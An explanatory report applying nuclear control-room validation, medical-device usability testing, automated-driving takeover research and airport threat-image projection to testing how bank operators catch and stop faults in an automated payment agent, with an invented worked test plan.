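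Before any crew enters the simulator, the company compares this list with the actual screens. A missing display counts as a *discrepancy*, the NRC's term for any departure from what the design should provide. A display that no task requires also counts, because clutter distracts people. A financial firm could do this check in a few days without a simulator. At Knight, it would have shown that the position screen omitted the limits staff were supposed to enforce.

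A control room can have thousands of displays and controls, so the company tests a sample of situations. The NRC wants the sample to vary the state of the plant, the tasks and the circumstances that make mistakes likely, such as night work or a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. Some scenarios should include failures of screens and alarms as well as pumps and valves.

Some test faults should also go beyond what the written procedures cover. The NRC gives the example of a leaking steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. Operators then lack the clearest sign of the leak and see only small changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. A missing price feed at Citigroup in 2022 similarly weakened a warning when the trader needed it.

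The NRC warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or likely to end well. The company then writes a script for each chosen scenario, with the starting conditions, the timing of each failure and the point at which the trial ends. The script also includes answers for the test staff who play people outside the control room. A bank would need similar scripts for staff playing the manager on call and the vendor's help desk, since operators will probably phone both.

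### Crews, simulator and test team

The simulator has to reproduce the whole room, including displays the scenario does not require, because an operator has to find the right display among all the others. Information should arrive with the same delays as in the plant. A financial firm that tests its staff on a copy of the live screen with fewer displays and shorter delays would underestimate how long they take to respond.

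Participants should resemble the people who will do the job. The NRC rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their good performance. The trials should include the smallest crew that the plant may have on duty.

Participants train until their performance stops improving noticeably, but they do not practise the test scenarios. Without this training, the trial would partly measure how quickly they learn the screens.

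The people who run the trial should have had no part in the design. They read every crew the same instructions, because a different briefing can change how people act. They also need training, since a tester who expects an alarm may alert the crew by glancing at the right screen. Each crew gets a similar mix of scenarios in a varied order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random because chance evens out differences only when there are many crews. A pilot trial with other participants comes first to find faults in the test.

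### Measures that decide and measures that explain

The company must choose its measures and the acceptable values before the trial. It must also state which of them are *pass/fail measures*, which determine whether the design is acceptable, and which are *diagnostic measures*, which help explain what people did. The choice depends on the scenario, but a typical division might look like this:

| Measure | In a control room | For a payment agent | Typical role |
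|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Temperature and pressure stay within limits | Money sent to wrong accounts stays below a limit | Pass/fail |
| Task time | The crew starts cooling in time | The operator confirms the stop in time | Pass/fail |
| Errors | The crew omits a step or acts on the wrong reactor | The operator misses a payment or stops the wrong agent | Pass/fail if serious, otherwise diagnostic |
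| Awareness of the situation | Answers about the state of the plant | Answers about which payments have left | Diagnostic |
| Workload | Ratings of effort and time pressure | The same ratings | Diagnostic |

The NRC lets engineers base a pass mark on a calculated requirement, a comparison with an existing system or with many earlier ones, or expert judgment. A firm's time budget is a calculated requirement. If the firm cannot calculate one, it can at least require that operators do no worse on the new screen than on the old one.

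Suppose two operators each take eight minutes to stop an agent when the limit is five. The first identifies the fault after a minute but cannot find the control. The second finds the control at once but thinks the agent is working normally. The first needs a better screen, while the second needs better information or training. The firm can distinguish these problems only if it measures what the operators understood as well as how long they took.

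Diagnostic measures can also reveal when an operator passed by luck. An operator who stops the right agent for the wrong reason meets the time limit but may fail next time. It makes more sense for the firm to investigate a low awareness score than to fail a design on that score alone, because a badly written questionnaire could lead it to reject a good screen.

Questions can spoil a trial if the operator learns from them where to look, as with "Have any payments gone to a new account?" The NRC wants measures to interfere as little as possible, so a firm could ask such questions after the scenario, or also ask them in trials without a fault.

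### Discrepancies, correction and retest

If a crew misses a pass mark, the company records a discrepancy and must resolve it before the NRC accepts the design. The company analyses which tasks and plant systems are affected, whether several small discrepancies add up to a serious one, and whether the same mistake might exist elsewhere. For example, one mislabelled control may be a reason to check all the labels.

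The company does not have to correct every discrepancy, but it must record its reasons for leaving one alone. After a correction, it should normally repeat the kind of test that revealed the problem and check that the change has not caused a new problem. If a bank moves its stop button because operators could not find it, the bank must have operators use the button in a similar scenario rather than rely on a photograph of the new screen.

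The final report also has to state the limits of the trial. The NRC gives the example, among others, that a simulator may not reproduce the conflict between safety and production. A bank's test environment has the same weakness.

### The NuScale validation

NuScale, an American reactor company, designed a plant in which six people would run 12 small reactors from one room. No such plant existed, so the company had to validate the control room on a simulator. Nuclear Engineering International reported that two crews completed three high-workload scenarios in August 2016 to test whether six operators were enough. The full validation followed in 2018, with three crews and 12 scenarios, according to slides by NuScale (2020).

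The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its final safety review of the design, describes the trial. NuScale selected 22 participants. Nine had held licences to operate commercial reactors, eight had other operating experience at commercial or naval reactors, and five were engineers who had never operated a reactor. They spent nine weeks in a classroom and ten weeks in the simulator before the trial, which lasted seven weeks. NRC staff watched for two of those weeks.

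The crews performed well. In every trial, they used no more than 28% of the available time to complete the actions that the risk analysis had identified as most important. For actions that directly prevent a severe accident, NuScale had required crews to finish within 75% of the available time, to allow for slower performance in a real plant. The crews made several errors, but none affected safety or involved the wrong equipment. Questionnaires and observers also indicated low workload and good awareness, which makes the result more convincing than the times alone.

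A firm could easily copy the 75% rule. With a time budget of five minutes, it would require its operators to finish within 3 minutes and 45 seconds in a drill.

The NRC's staff doubted that running each scenario with as few as two crews, as NuScale planned, would reveal enough problems or predict how other crews would perform. NuScale replied that its plant depends very little on its operators. After any accident the plant must be able to withstand, automatic systems keep it safe for at least 72 hours without human action, and they override an operator who makes a dangerous mistake. All three crews would also perform each of the six control-room actions in the risk analysis at least once. The NRC accepted this argument.

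A bank could rarely make the same argument for a payment agent. If a payment leaves within a minute and no other system can stop it, the outcome depends heavily on the operator, so the bank needs more trials than NuScale did.

NuScale also included some of the control room's designers among its observers, contrary to the NRC's guide. It argued that they knew what the design was meant to achieve and would see where it fell short. To limit bias, it trained the observers, used objective criteria for the most serious discrepancies and added two independent observers who could take a disagreement to senior management. This approach is a reasonable compromise for a small firm where only an agent's builders understand it well.

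NuScale's rating of one discrepancy is harder to defend as a model for others. The discrepancy involved crew failures and would have belonged in the most serious category, but the company justified a lower rating and so reported none in that category. The NRC reviewed the supporting analyses and agreed that the interface design had not caused the failures. But the validation was also meant to test people, training and procedures, so ruling out the interface as the cause does not show that the whole system worked. A financial firm should decide before the trial what counts as a serious failure and have its risk function, not the project team, approve any exception.

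NRC auditors later checked the records. The NRC says one aim was to make sure that design changes prompted by the trial had not undermined its results. The auditors examined a sample of corrections and found that NuScale had retested all but one by the same or a similar method. The exception relied on better training instead of a new design.

The trial could not show how well its results predicted performance in a working plant, because NuScale had not built one. The method is mature in that engineers and regulators have agreed on procedures for it, but this does not prove that crews who pass will succeed in a real accident. Such proof is difficult to obtain because real accidents are rare.

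### Medical devices: critical tasks and 15 users per group

Makers of medical devices carry out smaller trials. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks them to identify *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, such as setting the dose on an infusion pump. Representative users then perform these tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients at home would need at least 30.

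Dividing users into groups is useful in finance because people may use the same screen for different jobs. A firm might separate staff who approve payments from staff who monitor an agent, so that good results in the first group don't hide a problem in the second. If only eight people monitor the agent, the firm can test all of them.

The FDA does not set a minimum success rate for users. Instead, the manufacturer must investigate each error on a critical task, ask the user what happened, and consider whether a better design would reduce the risk. A bank could do the same when one operator out of 15 releases a large payment to the wrong account. A 93% success rate would not justify ignoring a screen that makes this error easy.

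The FDA also recommends a break between training and testing, because users forget. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. Many operators in finance will go much longer between their last training session and a serious fault, so a drill on the afternoon of a training course would overstate how well they would handle one.

### Automated cars: ten seconds to respond

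*UN Regulation No. 157*, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in their lane while the driver does something else. It first allowed such systems at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it prompts the driver to take over. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car can begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it switches on its hazard lights and stops. It can begin sooner if it has a severe fault.

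A car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h, and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. The system must keep driving safely over that distance, so it has to recognise most problems well before it needs help.

Drivers usually respond to a request to take over from an automated car in less than ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The means in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, and takeover times tended to vary more within slower groups. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

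Practice will probably make an operator faster in the fifth drill of a week than in the first. A firm should report the first drill's result separately, because operators won't have just rehearsed when a real fault occurs.

Individual drivers can be much slower than these averages. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from about 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have taken their time because nothing forced them to hurry. But people may also take their time in a real emergency if the warning does not make the urgency clear.

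For a firm with a fixed time budget, the slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose operators stop a faulty system after one minute in 18 drills and after ten minutes in the other two. The average is 1.9 minutes, well within a budget of five minutes, but one handover in ten is far too late. At Knight's rate of loss, a typical handover would cost about $10 million and a slow one about $102 million. The average helps estimate the total cost of many small incidents, but it is a poor measure of the risk of a single loss that the firm cannot survive. The firm should therefore also report the slowest time and the share of drills that exceeded the budget.

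The car's automatic stop deals with these slow cases. A payment agent could similarly stop sending payments and hold the rest if nobody responds to a serious alert within two minutes. The response would have to be more than clicking "acknowledge", or a busy operator could cancel the stop without understanding the alert. The firm would need to test the stop as well as the operator, because a car standing in a traffic lane is still in some danger, and so is a trading firm that suddenly stops trading while it holds a large position.

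### Can the method work in finance?

Nuclear operators' work is becoming more like monitoring an AI agent. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect operators of advanced reactors to do little by hand and to supervise automation through digital screens. They share Bainbridge's concern about people who rarely intervene, and add that such people can face a sudden rise in mental effort when something goes wrong. A bank's monitoring staff have the same problem, so the nuclear method addresses the right weakness, but banks and nuclear plants differ more in practical ways.

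NuScale's plant can go three days without operator action, while a trading fault can do its damage in seconds. In the nuclear method, designers deal with the fastest faults at the first step, when they decide what to automate. A financial firm can do the same before it chooses the faults for its drills.

**Frequent changes to software.** Control rooms change slowly. Idaho National Laboratory's *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report* records that operators of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania had new digital safety controls evaluated at a national laboratory in February 2023. The NRC (2026) announced its approval of the upgrade almost three years later. A bank may update an agent every week and cannot put its staff through 19 weeks of training and seven weeks of trials each time.

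The NRC asks for a new validation if a change affects what operators do, how demanding their work is or how they use the screens and procedures. It accepts that a minor change may need none, and a trial of a modification can concentrate on the tasks it affects. This rule would suit finance better than a list of algorithm changes that trigger validation, because it would also cover a redesigned alert screen. For an AI agent, the bank should also check whether reviewers still recognise its typical errors after the underlying model is updated, since a new version can make different mistakes while every screen stays the same.

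The nuclear industry has a technical standard for training simulators, which NuScale adapted for its validation. Finance has no equivalent standard for simulating operators' screens, and two banks that buy the same agent may connect it to different payment systems, alerts and approval rules. Building a realistic simulator for each firm would probably be expensive.

Financial firms already have most of what they need for such trials. A reactor simulator has to calculate how water, steam and fuel behave, and NuScale had to do this for a plant that did not exist. A bank can take one day's payments, remove the customers' personal details, change 30 account numbers and replay the day on a copy of the normal screen. After the bank has built this setup, another trial takes little more than the operators' time. The bank can also replay the same day for every operator, which makes their results easy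 to compare.

Replayed data work less well once the operator starts to act, because recorded prices do not move when a trader in the simulator sells a large position. Knight's trades moved real prices. The firm can use a replay to measure how long the trader takes to notice and stop a fault, but it needs a model of the market to estimate what the remaining position would cost. Payments are easier to simulate, because test staff can play the receiving bank and answer a recall request from a script. The case for cheap simulation is therefore strong for payments and for the first part of a trading incident, but weaker for the clean-up.

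Unlike equipment faults in a nuclear plant, fraudsters can adapt to the controls they face. They can learn a bank's review limit and keep each payment just below it, or flood the operators with false alarms before the real attack. Test scenarios that were demanding in January may therefore be out of date by June, and an operator who passed them may have learned to recognize only older fraud methods.

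The NRC's requirement to include problems that no procedure covers helps with this, but the bank also needs someone to invent them. It could keep half of its scenarios unchanged to compare results from year to year, and have its fraud investigators write new ones for the other half before each round. The investigators could also watch a few trials and adapt their attack to what the operator does. These adaptive trials are hard to compare, so the bank should use them to find weaknesses and base the pass mark on the scripted trials.

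## A worked test plan for a payment agent

Aldermoor Bank is an invented example, and all its figures are assumptions. Its payment agent handles 12,000 supplier payments a day, averaging £1,000 each. It is meant to release 11,700 by itself and refer the 300 least certain cases to a team of six operators. It runs for ten hours a day, so about 20 payments go out every minute.

Each operator works seven hours a day, which gives the team 42 hours. Reviewing referred payments, at five minutes each, uses 25 of those hours. One operator always watches the monitoring screen, which uses another ten hours and leaves seven for everything else.

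Before the bank lets the agent release payments without approval, it wants evidence that this team can catch the agent's errors and stop the agent in time. The bank's test plan is a small version of the integrated system validation that reactor companies carry out.

### Scope, claims and pass criteria

The plan covers the operators and everything they use: the referral queue, the monitoring screen, the alerts, the stop button, the written procedures and the phone list. It records the version of each item. Model validators test the agent's accuracy separately, and engineers confirm that the stop button cuts the agent's access to the payment system.

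The risk function writes down the claims and pass criteria before any operator takes part, so that the results don't influence the criteria. For example, if it had already seen an operator take nine minutes, it would be tempted to set the limit at ten.

| Claim about the operators | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| They have the information each task requires | Nothing is missing from the screens or procedures |
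| They stop an agent that pays the wrong accounts | Every trial ends within 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| They stop an agent that sends duplicates | Every trial ends within 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| They stop the agent when the stop button fails | Every trial ends within 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| They leave a healthy agent running | At most one needless stop in 30 trials |
| They notice a slow decline in accuracy | They find it the same day in at least two of three trials |
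| They catch wrong payments in the queue | Each operator catches at least 16 of 20 |
| They release correct payments | They reject at most 5% of them |
| They can make the urgent payments by hand | They complete 1,500 in seven hours |

### The time budget

The time limits come from a simple formula:

time budget = tolerated loss ÷ loss rate

Aldermoor's board will tolerate a loss of £200,000 from one incident. If a fault sends every payment to the wrong account and the bank recovers nothing, it loses £20,000 a minute (20 payments of £1,000). The time budget is therefore ten minutes, starting from the first wrong payment, which may be well before the first alert.

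The formula assumes a steady loss rate. If a fault spreads and the rate rises from zero by £4,000 a minute every minute, the loss after *t* minutes is £2,000 × *t*². The loss still reaches £200,000 after ten minutes, but an operator who acts two minutes late adds £88,000 to it, compared with £40,000 at the steady rate.

Like NuScale, the bank requires its operators to finish within 75% of the available time. It divides the 7 minutes and 30 seconds among the five steps of a handover:

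| Step | Time allowed | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3:00 | See that payments are going wrong |
| Understand | 2:30 | Establish that the agent is the likely source |
| Decide | 1:00 | Choose to stop it, without asking a manager |
| Act | 0:30 | Use the stop button |
| Confirm | 0:30 | Check that no more payments are leaving |
| Reserve | 2:30 | |

Only the total time counts towards passing. An operator who takes four minutes to notice the fault but finishes in seven has passed. The bank uses the time for each step to decide what to improve if somebody fails.

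### Four faults

In the first scenario, a corrupted supplier file sends payments to the wrong payees. The first sign is a rise in warnings that the payee's name does not match the account. Two minutes later, a tester playing a supplier phones to ask where the money is.

The second fault makes the agent send duplicates. If it sent 100 payments a minute, 80 of them duplicates, the bank would lose £80,000 a minute and have a time budget of two and a half minutes, which is too short for a person to respond. The bank therefore sets an automatic limit of 40 payments a minute, which leaves room for at most about 20 duplicates. This reduces the loss rate to £20,000 a minute and gives the operators ten minutes again. The trial includes duplicates but keeps the total payment rate just below the limit, because the operators would have to stop those duplicates themselves.

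Silent drift is much slower. After an update, the agent begins to misread 1% of payments. The bank loses about £200 a minute, so its time budget is 1,000 minutes, or one and two-thirds working days. No alert appears, and operators can't be expected to notice the change by watching the screen, so they check a random sample of 250 released payments each day.

If 1% of payments are wrong, the sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If operators recognise only 80% of the wrong payments they check, their chance of finding at least one falls to 87%. Even a healthy agent makes occasional errors, so operators who find one wrong payment should check a second sample before anyone stops the agent. At a minute and a half per payment, the daily check takes more than six of the team's seven spare hours.

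In the last scenario, the operator presses the stop button and the screen displays "stopped", but payments keep going out. The operator has to notice this on the list of outgoing payments, then phone the technicians who run the payment gateway and have them disconnect the agent. The operator still has ten minutes for all of this, including the failed attempt.

### Participants and measures

All six operators take part, including the newest. The testers come from the risk function and did not help build the agent. In some trials, the manager on call does not answer the phone.

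Each operator completes 15 half-hour sessions on a copy of the normal screens, spread over several weeks. Four sessions contain the wrong-payee fault, three contain the duplicates, three contain the failed stop button, and five contain no fault. Operators know that each session is a test, but not whether anything will go wrong. The order of the sessions differs between operators. Across the team, this gives 60 sessions with a fault and 30 without. Drift is tested later, on real payments.

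The testers time each step and record how much money the agent paid out before the operator stopped it and whether the operator stopped anything else. Afterwards, they ask the operator what seemed to be wrong.

They also decide in advance which trials they may discard. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes such a rule at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose undercover testers try to carry fake weapons and bombs through airport security. One TSA office excludes results from officers who have already faced the same test item. It must define its exclusions before testing so that nobody can use them to reach a desired result. Aldermoor discards a trial if the simulator crashes, but not because the operator was tired.

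### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators stop the agent in time in 95% of cases. The chance that they succeed in *n* independent trials in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. If the bank sees 59 successes in 59 trials, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. With one failure, it needs 93 trials to make the same claim.

Fifteen successes without a failure are much weaker evidence. At the same confidence level, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. Testing with the FDA's 15 users per group is therefore useful for finding design problems, but it cannot show that failures are rare.

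Aldermoor's 60 trials look like enough, but they are not independent. An operator who misunderstands the stop button will probably fail several trials for the same reason, while one who has mastered it will pass them all. The tenth result from one person therefore adds less information than the first result from somebody new. A standard approximate correction is

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

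where *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number per operator and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same operator. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials are worth 60 ÷ 2.8, or about 21. If all of them succeed, a failure rate of up to 13% is still possible. For the wrong-payee fault alone, 24 trials are worth 15, which leaves the 18% calculated above.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The bank cannot estimate it from passes and failures if nobody fails, though it can check whether the same people are always slow.

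More trials with the same six operators would not solve the problem, because at this correlation they can never provide more than 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 effective trials. To reach 59, the bank would need about 36 people doing two trials each.

The bank can reasonably treat the six operators as the whole team, rather than a sample from a larger one, if it only wants to know the average performance of its present staff. But people leave and others replace them, and ten successes by one operator are still compatible with a failure rate of 26% for that person.

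Aldermoor should therefore report the 13% failure rate and decide whether to accept it. If a serious fault occurs every two years, that rate means one failed handover about every 15 years. If the board thinks this is too often, tighter automatic limits would help more than another month of trials.

### Seeded cases and the override rate

For the referral queue, the testers prepare wrong payments that look like the agent's ordinary work. Some have a changed account number, some are for an invoice the bank has already paid, and some have a misplaced decimal point. The operator can find each error from the documents on the screen.

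If an operator catches 16 of 20 errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, it would run from 71% to 87%. A pass mark of 16 is still useful for telling good operators from poor ones. Someone who catches 90% of errors in the long run will reach it about 96% of the time, and someone who catches 60% only about 5% of the time. However, in a team of six who all catch 90%, the chance that at least one falls short is almost one in four. An operator who misses the mark therefore gets another 20 cases before the bank draws any conclusion.

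As in the experiments on loan reviewers, the bank also has to count false alarms. Rejecting 5% of the correct referrals would delay about 15 supplier payments a day. Operators give a reason for each rejection, and a second person checks whether the rejection was justified.

The override rate cannot replace any of this, as two invented teams with 1,000 referrals each illustrate:

| | Good agent, attentive operators | Poor agent, inattentive operators |
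|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments referred | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong payments rejected | 9 | 15 |
| Correct payments rejected | 11 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong payments released | 1 | 85 |

A manager who studied approval patterns, as the FSB advises, would see the same approval rate in both teams. But with 20 seeded cases per operator, the attentive operators would catch about 18 each and the inattentive ones about 3.

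### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have used seeded cases on a far larger scale than any bank is likely to. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted.

Airports do this partly because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in laboratory searches can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people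 also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, and decide faster that nothing is there. A payment reviewer who becomes faster and rejects fewer payments may therefore be getting worse at catching bad ones, even though the figures look like improvement.

Seeding can reduce the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials that always contained a target helped the students find more of the rare letters in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. In one experiment, the share they found rose from 68% to 76%. The benefit seemed to come from the students' impression that targets were more common, not from the feedback.

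The extra trials did not help with a letter that never appeared in them. If Aldermoor seeded only changed account numbers, its operators might get no better at finding duplicate invoices. It should therefore seed every type of error it can think of and keep adding new ones.

The bank should not count on a large improvement, though. A quarter of the trials in that experiment were extra ones, far more than a bank could put in a working queue. In an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserted test cases did no better than having two people examine each image. Seeding is more dependable for measuring performance than for improving it.

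The best evidence on measurement comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items in undercover testers' bags. However, the screeners caught 79% of the testers' items, a lower rate than for planted threats. Aldermoor should likewise expect its operators to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

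Buser and colleagues also calculated how many planted threats an airport needs to compare individual screeners. With about 100 per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Reaching 80% took an average of 214 per screener. The formula they used gives only about 32% for 20 cases. If payment operators vary as much as screeners do, most of the difference between an operator who catches 17 and one who catches 19 is luck, and the bank should not rank its staff on these scores.

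Easy cases make comparison even harder. The average score at this airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the stored images. Once the average passed 90%, the airport needed more planted threats to detect differences between screeners. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Planted cases can also look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of threats among loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those in bags.

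In a follow-up with 83 screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that badly aligned threats were easier to spot, but estimated that removing this flaw would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A bank's seeded payments could have more obvious flaws, such as round amounts or sequential invoice numbers. Before the trial, the testers can mix them with real payments and ask a colleague from another team to pick out the fakes.

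### Deceiving staff and endangering customers

Operators may reasonably object to a manager who plants false payments in their work and counts their mistakes. The bank can answer most of this objection by telling them about the tests in advance. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and the method still distinguished good performance from bad. Aldermoor tells its operators and their representatives that about 3% of referrals will be seeded, which types of error these referrals may contain, and who will see the results. It keeps only the timing secret. After each decision, the screen shows whether the payment was a test.

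The bank also promises not to discipline anyone for a low score on 20 cases, since such a score is mostly chance. It should tell operators in advance that anyone who keeps missing errors after 100 cases will need training or different work. With nine seeded cases a day shared across the team, each operator will reach 100 after about 67 working days.

The risk to customers is a more serious objection, because a seeded payment must not leave the bank if an operator approves it. Aldermoor's seeded payments carry a hidden mark, and the payment gateway rejects any payment with that mark. The account numbers also all belong to the bank. Engineers test both safeguards before the first case enters the queue. Seeded cases also take up 45 minutes of staff time a day, which could slightly delay real payments.

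The operator might also relax after finding a test. An airport screener who finds a planted gun might assume that the real bag is safe, so the screener has to examine the image again without the gun. Aldermoor avoids this by making the whole payment artificial, so there is no real payment left to check.

Seeding also changes what the bank is measuring. If three of the 300 daily referrals are really wrong, seeding nine more errors quadruples the total. Operators who expect more errors will probably catch a larger share of them, so a good result applies only while the seeding continues. The bank therefore continues seeding after launch.

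### Working without the agent

Anyone who decides to stop the agent also has to decide who will make the payments. If six people do nothing else and each clear 40 payments an hour for seven hours, they can handle 6 × 40 × 7 = 1,680, or 14% of the day's 12,000. The other 10,320 have to wait.

A short stop nevertheless costs little. If an operator stops the agent for 30 minutes and nobody makes payments by hand, 600 payments build up. Once restarted, the agent can work at its limit of 40 a minute, twice the usual rate, and clear the backlog in another 30 minutes. Suppose the stop costs the bank £3,000 in overtime and complaints. Waiting five more minutes to be sure of a fault costs £100,000 if the fault is real. The operator should therefore stop the agent as soon as the chance of a real fault exceeds 3%.

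This threshold is much lower than most people would choose by instinct, so the bank has to put it in the procedure and train operators to use it. Any operator may stop the agent without permission, and nobody has to justify a stop that turns out to be needless. The trials limit needless stops to help testers detect a confusing screen, not to make operators hesitate.

After a stop that lasts all day, the agent would need most of the next day to catch up, even at double speed, and some suppliers would not get money they need for wages. A manager therefore has to decide within 30 minutes of any stop whether to restart the agent or begin manual work. In manual work, the team starts with a list of urgent payments, which the bank has limited to 1,500 a day.

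Six operators can just manage this list, but five can make only 1,400 payments, so some would be missed if one person were on holiday. The bank therefore needs a seventh trained person or a shorter list. It also needs to test the rate of 40 payments an hour over a full shift, because people who can keep it up for 20 minutes may slow down later. For the first few months, keeping the old payment software ready would be a better fallback than entering payments by hand, however many people were available.

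### From walkthrough to live drill

The bank tests in four stages, so that it finds cheap problems before expensive ones.

A desk walkthrough takes half a day. The operators sit with the testers and go through each fault on printed screens, pointing to the information they would use. Nobody times them. The bank would discover at this stage that the phone list has no number for the gateway technicians.

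The 90 simulator sessions come next, followed by *shadow running*. For about three weeks, the agent prepares real payments but the old software sends them, so no mistake can reach a customer. The operators review the agent's referrals as they would after launch. The testers mix in nine seeded cases a day for 14 days, which gives each operator the 20 that the plan requires. On three of those days, the testers also alter 1% of the agent's other payments to see whether the daily sample reveals the drift.

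The last stage is an unannounced drill on the live system after launch. On a quiet afternoon, the testers make the agent send £1 payments to accounts that belong to the bank, with the same warnings that a wrong-payee fault would produce. The agent sends 20 payments a minute for up to ten minutes, so the drill moves no more than £200. The operator on duty stops the real agent, which delays real payments for a few minutes. One tester sits with the gateway technicians and can end the drill at any time.

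Such a drill is hard to keep secret. GAO compared tests by TSA headquarters with tests that airports ran on themselves, and found screeners at passenger checkpoints performed better in the airports' own tests. Staff could often tell a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint, and at another, a screener said testers always used the same bag. A different TSA office told the airport's director only just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, before word could spread.

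Aldermoor follows that example. Two senior managers know the date, and the testers do not appear in the payments office. One successful drill is very weak evidence of how often operators would succeed, but it can reveal a missing permission or an outdated phone number that would not show up in the simulator. If operators are much slower in live drills than in the simulator, the bank should trust the live times.

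### When to test again

Changes to IT systems were the leading cause of IT incidents at British financial firms in 2018, according to FCA figures reproduced in a Bank of England staff paper. The paper also describes a British bank that reversed a software upgrade in June 2012. The old and new versions were incompatible, and the disruption affected about 6.5 million customers. Reversing a change therefore carries risks too, as Knight's technicians also learned.

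| Trigger | What Aldermoor repeats |
|---|---|
| New or reversed version of the agent's model | Seeded cases and the drift test |
| Change to a screen, alert or stop control | Simulator trials of the affected tasks |
| Two or more new operators | Simulator trials and seeded cases for the new staff |
| Rise of 10% or more in volume or average payment | Time budget, then any trial that no longer meets it |
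| Real incident or failed live drill | The scenario closest to what happened |
| Twelve months without any of these | One trial of each fault per operator, and a live drill |

The fourth trigger is easy to overlook because the system itself has not changed. If the average payment rises from £1,000 to £1,250, the loss rate becomes £25,000 a minute and the time budget falls to eight minutes. Operators then have to finish within six minutes, so someone who passed in 6 minutes and 50 seconds would no longer pass. The bank measures the rise since the last test, so several small increases are counted together.

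### The validation file

The bank collects the results of every trial, even those the testers discarded, in one file that an auditor or supervisor can check. Missing results are a particular problem if they tend to be the bad ones. In 2016, GAO had to recommend that airports submit complete results of their planted-threat tests to the TSA's national database.

Each entry also needs an owner and a deadline. From 2015 to September 2018, TSA inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses found in covert tests to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. By the end of that period, the process had formally resolved none of them. Deciding which office was responsible for a weakness took up to seven months. GAO partly blamed the lack of deadlines.

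Testers also need to take care when they assign causes to failures. TSA testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the task seriously. The testers GAO observed mostly chose the same cause by default, after ruling out the other two. Aldermoor's testers replay the screen recording with the operator before they write anything down, and they can choose "the screen was misleading" as a cause.

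Aldermoor's file might look like this at the end of the first round:

| Claim | Test | Evidence | Result | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is complete | Desk walkthrough | Marked-up screens | One phone number missing; added | Payments manager | 7 Sept 2026 |
| Operators stop wrong payments | 24 simulator trials | Logs, recordings | Passed; slowest 6:50; failure rate of up to 18% possible | Head of operational risk | 16 Oct 2026 |
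| Operators stop duplicates | 18 simulator trials | Logs, recordings | Passed; slowest 5:40; failure rate of up to 21% possible | Head of operational risk | 16 Oct 2026 |
| Operators leave a healthy agent running | 30 simulator trials | Logs, interviews | Passed; one needless stop | Head of operational risk | 16 Oct 2026 |
| Operators cope with a failed stop button | 18 simulator trials | Logs, recordings | **Failed**; 3 trials over the limit | Head of payment technology | 16 Oct 2026 |
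| The same, with a new stop message | 18 new trials | Logs, recordings | Passed; slowest 7:05 | Head of payment technology | 6 Nov 2026 |
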